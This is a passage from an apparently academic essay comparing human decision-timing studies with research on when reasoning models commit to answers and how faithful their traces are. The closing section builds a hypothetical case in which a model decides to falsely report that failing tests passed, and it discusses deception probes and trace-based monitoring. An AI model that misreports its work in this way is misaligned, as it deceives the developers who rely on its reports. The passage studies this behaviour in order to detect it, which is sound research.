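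A participant handed the wrong photograph still has any memory they formed of choosing the original. After researchers edit a transcript, any memory of the model's original choice could survive only in its activity at earlier tokens, which is where Lindsey looked for it in the experiment with the word "bread".

### What carries over

Libet's critics showed that an early signal may be only a leaning. In the accumulator model, activity can come close to the threshold and fall back, and Soon's early predictions were only a little better than chance. Probes on language models predict answers far more accurately, and on some easy questions the answer was probably settled before the trace began. Yet on the anachronism task, where a probe predicted the answers almost perfectly, false traces changed more than half of them.

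A strong signal in a model's activity may also give researchers little control over the outcome. Okcu and colleagues could estimate from the model's activity how concentrated its preference was on one move in the maze (a rank correlation of 0.77), but steering at the same tokens worked no better than a random push. A different intervention might have succeeded.

The error of looking back from the ending carries over almost exactly. Suppose a model answers one prompt many times and we keep only the traces that end in outcome $a$. If $p_t$ is again the share of continuations from token $t$ that end in $a$, its average over the traces we kept is

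$$p_0 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_t)}{p_0},$$

where the variance is taken over *all* traces from the prompt. Say $p_0$ is 0.2, and by the twentieth sentence half of the traces have a $p_t$ of 0.1 and the other half 0.3. The average over all traces is still 0.2. Among those that end in $a$ it is 0.25, because three quarters of them come from the second half. The variance never shrinks as the text gets longer, so the average over the selected traces can only rise or stay level. It would do so even though $p_t$ has no tendency to rise, much as the readiness potential's ramp can come from averaging only the recordings that end in a movement.

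Commitment points have a similar problem, since researchers find them by taking the final answer and checking when it stopped changing. Zhang and colleagues warn that simple rules for spotting commitment while the model is still writing can stop too early, although calibrated detectors worked in their controlled tasks. In the maze, a baseline given the length of the trace, which is known only after the trace ends, predicted how concentrated the model's preference was with a correlation of 0.64. This was not far below the 0.77 for predictions from the model's activity. The activity may therefore have partly reflected how close the model was to finishing.

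As a remedy, Rusconi and Valleriani propose measuring how much information a signal at an ordinary moment gives about the outcome, without using when the outcome occurs. For their random walker, this was exactly zero, even though the classifier had seemed to predict the light several steps ahead. They note that measuring this in brains would take long recordings, with and without the event. It is much easier with language models because researchers can save every trace, including those in which the signal appeared but the model then did something else.

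Results on easy or arbitrary choices may not extend to harder ones. In the charity experiment, a clear readiness potential appeared only before arbitrary choices. Similarly, in Boppana's comparison, DeepSeek-R1's answer was readable well before the text revealed it on recall questions, but not on graduate-level science questions. Early commitment would be less of a concern if it were limited to easy questions, where the trace is unnecessary anyway.

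In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step of a trace, they checked whether the model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two checks agreed at 61.9 per cent of steps on average. Agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy most, but we would expect it to be higher there if models committed early only on questions that needed no reasoning.

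Low agreement may have causes other than early commitment. The measure tracks the correct answer rather than the one the model eventually gives, and the checks also disagree when the answer has appeared in the text but its probability is low. Li and colleagues do have some evidence for their interpretation, since they found that low agreement went with a longer gap between the model's apparent commitment and the written answer.

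The paper calls 58 per cent of the mismatches "confabulated" steps, meaning that the probability hardly changed while the model went on writing. It presents this label as only descriptive. Its finding that the committed answer never changed during these steps is close to true by definition. Better evidence is that replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

The type of problem affected agreement more than the model did. For Qwen2.5-32B, agreement was 0.90 on a broad knowledge test and 0.04 on a planning task. Human results also vary with the type of decision. Pech's team found a larger readiness potential before rewarded choices than before arbitrary ones. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a result will extend to another kind of decision.

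A person's fluent explanation is weak evidence that they know what caused their choice. Raters could not distinguish people's explanations of swapped choices from their explanations of real ones, and the split-brain patient P.S. explained the shovel with complete confidence. A plausible trace can mislead its readers in the same way. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by the same group in which people judged answers they could not check. Adding the trace, or a summary of it, raised people's trust in both right and wrong answers, so they accepted more wrong ones.

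Fluent reasons can still be true. The people who chose between homes in Morris's study described their priorities accurately, and they presumably sounded fluent too. How an explanation sounds is a poor way to tell whether it is true.

### Where the analogy breaks

A participant in Libet's experiment reported the position of the spot after the wrist had moved, so the report could not have affected the movement. A reasoning trace can affect what follows, because each written token becomes an input to the next forward pass. Levy and colleagues distinguish a log, which records what a process has done, from a state, which holds what the process needs to continue. The W report is an entry in a log. A trace may read like a log, but the model uses it as a state, which is why GPT-OSS 20B tended to follow reasoning transplanted from a different decision.

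Libet's conclusion that awareness came too late to start the act has no direct equivalent for reasoning traces. A model may well settle on an answer before it writes the sentence announcing it, but the earlier sentences in the trace are still inputs to the process that settles the answer.

The order of events differs too. P.S. and the people who praised a face they had not chosen explained their choices after making them, so their explanations could affect only later choices. A trace comes before the answer, so a bad reason in it can help produce that answer. For example, a model with a bias towards C may write a false premise that supports C and then rely on it. The closest human case is the bias that Russo and colleagues found during decisions, where an early preference distorted how people judged later facts.

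Timing is much simpler to establish in a trace because the order of the tokens is known. Researchers don't have to ask when the model became aware of a token, so they avoid the errors that come from misreading a clock or from a beep that shifts the report. They still have to decide which token counts as stating the answer, and that choice affects the result. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with stricter templates that made every answer easy to detect, the model's preference still stabilised before the answer appeared, but by a smaller margin.

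The largest practical difference is that researchers can rerun a model from the same prefix many times, but cannot return a person to the state they were in 300 milliseconds before moving. Studies of people compare trials that each start from a different brain state, and a movement may look unpredictable only because the electrodes missed something that determined it. With a fixed prefix and fixed weights, nearly all the remaining variation comes from token sampling. Researchers can therefore measure how likely a different outcome still was at that point by sampling repeatedly.

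Training also shapes what a model writes. In the method that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, a program checks the final answer but nothing checks the trace, and the developer adjusts the model to make outputs with correct answers more likely. Their group has argued that one common version of this training, which spreads the reward evenly over all the tokens, favours longer traces. If so, some of the text after the commitment point may be a by-product of training and tell us little about deliberation.

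Developers sometimes also train for the appearance of the trace. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so DeepSeek retrained it on curated, readable examples. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, this made the answers less accurate without any measured improvement in the validity of the reasoning. People also learn which reasons others will accept, but an experimenter can't change a person's upbringing and repeat the test. Experimenters can retrain a model, and retraining Qwen3-8B to decide without reasoning was enough to make its decision to speak detectable at the end of the prompt.

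### What written steps let a model compute

A forward pass goes through the same number of layers however long the question is, which limits the problems a model can solve without writing intermediate steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much written steps raise this limit for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

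Suppose a conjuror hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups $n$ times. To find the ball, we can note its position after every swap, which takes $n$ short notes. We need to remember only one of five possible positions at any time, so this is an example of a finite-state problem. Let $t(n)$ be the number of steps that a transformer may write before answering an input of length $n$, and let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve in that many steps. The main result is

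$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

The left side means that a transformer can use about $t(n)$ written steps to solve any problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ moves. In the proof, the transformer simulates one move with each step and looks back at earlier steps for the information it needs. The right side means that $t(n)$ written steps can't solve a problem that needs more memory than about $t(n) + \log n$. They also can't solve one that needs more time than roughly $t(n)^2 + n^2$.

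| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within a small class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About $\log n$ | At most, problems that need very little memory |
| About $n$ | All finite-state problems, including the cups |
| About $n^2$ | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
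| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. The claim that transformers can't solve the cup problem without written steps depends on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than the class containing such problems. The positive results also assume an idealised form of attention and slight changes to the usual design. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related theorem by Li and colleagues that written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

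These theorems also apply to simple probes on the activity before the trace, because one pass followed by a simple probe is still a computation without written steps. If the conjecture is true, no such probe could reliably predict the ball's true position after a long enough sequence of swaps. But a model that tracks the cups reliably in writing will almost always find the ball, so its answer is settled from the bare prompt even if no simple probe can decode it. Libet's argument doesn't apply to such a case because it begins with an early signal.

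The theorems are about what *some* transformer could do on inputs of every length. They don't show that any trained model uses its steps this way, and a short sequence of swaps may fit into a single pass. The steps also don't have to be in readable English, since a transformer could simulate the machine in any code it can read back.

### The case against reading traces as thoughts

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a model's answers improve when it writes tokens first, but they deny that readers can treat those tokens as the steps that led to the answer. Their best evidence comes from small transformers trained to find paths through mazes.

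For each training maze, the researchers supplied the correct path and a record of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, had found it. The trained model wrote its own record before giving a path. Because A\* follows fixed rules, the researchers could check every line of that record. The record's validity was only loosely related to whether the path was correct.

They then trained other models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the search record of a different maze. These models found paths about as well as models trained on the correct records, and sometimes better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Reinforcement learning improved the paths further, even in models trained on swapped records, though the records these models produced remained almost entirely invalid.

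The length of a record was also a poor sign of effort. Models trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long records and failed when the researchers gave them an open space with no walls, which A\* could have solved with very little computation.

The same group also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, pairing correct answers with either correct or incorrect traces. The models trained on incorrect traces gave better answers. This result helps answer a possible objection that we can learn little about language models from a small network trained on mazes.

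A stronger reply is that swapping the records changes what the model learns. A model trained only on irrelevant records is likely to learn to ignore their meaning. The experiment shows that a trace can help without being meaningful, but not that a model trained on relevant text ignores what the text means.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) supports this reply with traces that models wrote themselves. The researchers tested 25 models, comparing a shorter and a longer trace by the same model that followed the same plan for the same question. The extra length made practically no difference to the accuracy of the independently trained reasoning models. Longer traces did help some other models, and the gain was associated with text that checked the result. When the researchers replaced every number with a placeholder, the advantage of the longer traces grew, and meaningless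 filler of the same length recovered none of it. The researchers conclude that neither extra computation nor meaning alone explains the results. Still, the content of the text clearly mattered, as it did when Cox's team made small false edits and the answers flipped.

Tests that delete text are harder to interpret. Weiyan Shi, a co-author of one such study, warned in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that the steps may not be linked to the output, since removing half of them barely hurt performance. But the remaining half may contain the same information, as Dalton's work on backups in addition tasks suggests.

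Kambhampati and colleagues also object to the attention given to DeepSeek-R1 writing "aha". People say it when something has changed in their minds, but the researchers argue that a model has no such internal state, and that its next pass differs from the last only in having one more token of input. This goes too far, because the pass that produced "aha" may have just computed something new, which later passes can read from the cache. The word alone is poor evidence of an insight, but Boppana links such words to shifts in the probe's prediction, which suggests that they carry some information about changes in the model.

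Their strongest point is that a reader can't tell from the text which kind of model wrote it. Training that rewards only the answer does nothing to preserve the meaning of the trace, and they expect traces to become less readable as such training continues. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), also from this group, therefore calls it unwise to rely on traces for monitoring in safety-critical settings until there is better evidence that they correspond to internal computation.

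Kambhampati and colleagues would rather users check the solution than the trace. That works for a path through a maze, but less well when a model may be misleading its user about something the user can't check. A trace that reveals the problem only sometimes would still be useful in that case, as long as nobody treats a trace that shows no problem as proof of honesty. Their objection also doesn't cover tool calls, which must have a meaning outside the model to work.

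### A trace that turns towards deception

Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a program and report whether the tests pass. The tests fail. Halfway through its trace, the model writes that it could simply say they passed, then reports in its final message that they did. The decision to deceive may have come before the trace began, at that sentence in the trace, or only when the model wrote the final message.

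Resampling can distinguish these hypotheses. The figures below are invented and show how often the final message would be deceptive.

| Test | Settled before the trace | Settled at the sentence | Settled only at the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample from the bare prompt | 97% | 20% | 20% |
| Resample from just before the sentence | 97% | 25% | 20% |
| Resample from just after it | 98% | 97% | 25% |
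| Resample from the end of the trace | 99% | 99% | 30% |
| Replace the sentence and continue | 97% | 10% | 20% |

In the last row, the replacement should be a sentence the model might have written at that point. A researcher's sentence could be so unlike the model's own writing that we would learn only how the model handles strange text. Kortukov's method avoids this by choosing among several sentences that the model has proposed.

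Even when the prompt alone determines that a model will lie, the lie may depend on the reasoning trace. Similarly, a multiplication problem has only one correct answer, but a model may need to write out the steps to reach it. To find out whether a lie depends on the trace, researchers would have to replace most of the reasoning with honest alternatives and see whether the message changes. If the message becomes honest, the deception depended on the written reasoning. If it stays deceptive, that reasoning probably had little effect on it.

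A study also has to include traces that end honestly. If researchers collect only traces that end in a lie and search backwards for a suspicious sentence, they will often find one, and the average probability of deception will have risen over the course of those traces for the reason given earlier. They need to know how many traces contain a similar sentence but end honestly, because a model that mentions lying and rejects it has done what we would want.

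In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave five open reasoning models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, and tried to predict whether the final response would refuse or comply. They cut each trace after every sentence, had the model respond from there, and used automated judges to label the responses. Their probe read the model's activity at the end of a sentence.

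The text of the traces could be misleading. In one case, the model wrote in its trace that the request was illegal and that it should not answer, but then gave instructions. Seven graduate students who read complete traces predicted the responses less well than the probe, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not. The probe could use the model's activity after 20 sentences to predict responses that came up to 50 sentences later.

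The probe's advantage over methods that read the text depends on the model and the score. These are results for complete traces on one set of requests:

| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text method | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, best text method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

F1 combines the share of refusals that a method finds with the share of its predicted refusals that are correct, at one cut-off. PR-AUC summarises the same two quantities over all cut-offs. The probe scores highest on F1 for all three models, but on PR-AUC a classifier that reads the text matches it for the second model and beats it for the third. Chan and colleagues conclude that activity is the more reliable signal. Their data support this well for s1.1-7B and less well for the other two models.

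The early predictions show that the response was decodable, but they don't show that it was settled, because a probe could do well by recognising which requests a model usually refuses. In Kortukov's experiment, choosing among one model's own sentences greatly changed how often it complied. This suggests that the outcome often remains open and that refusals, at least in that model, depend a good deal on the rest of the trace.

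However, complying with a harmful request is not deception. A model that explains how to smuggle drugs does so openly, and a judge can recognise this from the response alone. To label a message as deceptive, a judge also has to know whether the model had information showing that the message was false. A mismatch between what a model can report and what it does is not enough to show deception. In three of the maze failures, for example, Okcu and colleagues found that the model walked into a wall it had correctly reported. The failing-tests case is easier to judge because the log shows whether the model had seen the test results.

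A deception probe trained on staged lies might also do badly on real ones. Zhang and colleagues could read a model's preference between two answers from its activity with a correlation of about 0.95 when they trained and tested on the same kind of prompt. The correlation fell to about 0.4 when they applied a readout to a prompt wording it had not been trained on.

Deception may also be rare in ordinary use, whereas up to three quarters of the examples in Chan's data were unsafe. Suppose 100 of 10,000 traces end in deception, and a probe detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 585 traces, of which only about 15 per cent would be deceptive.

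The evidence on when outcomes settle comes mainly from multiple-choice questions, mathematics, tool calls, maze moves and refusals. Some of Kortukov's prompts tested whether a model would side with a user who was wrong. This is closer to deception, but a model can do it without saying anything it has evidence against. For a lie like the one about the tests, most of the measurements needed to choose between the three hypotheses are still missing.
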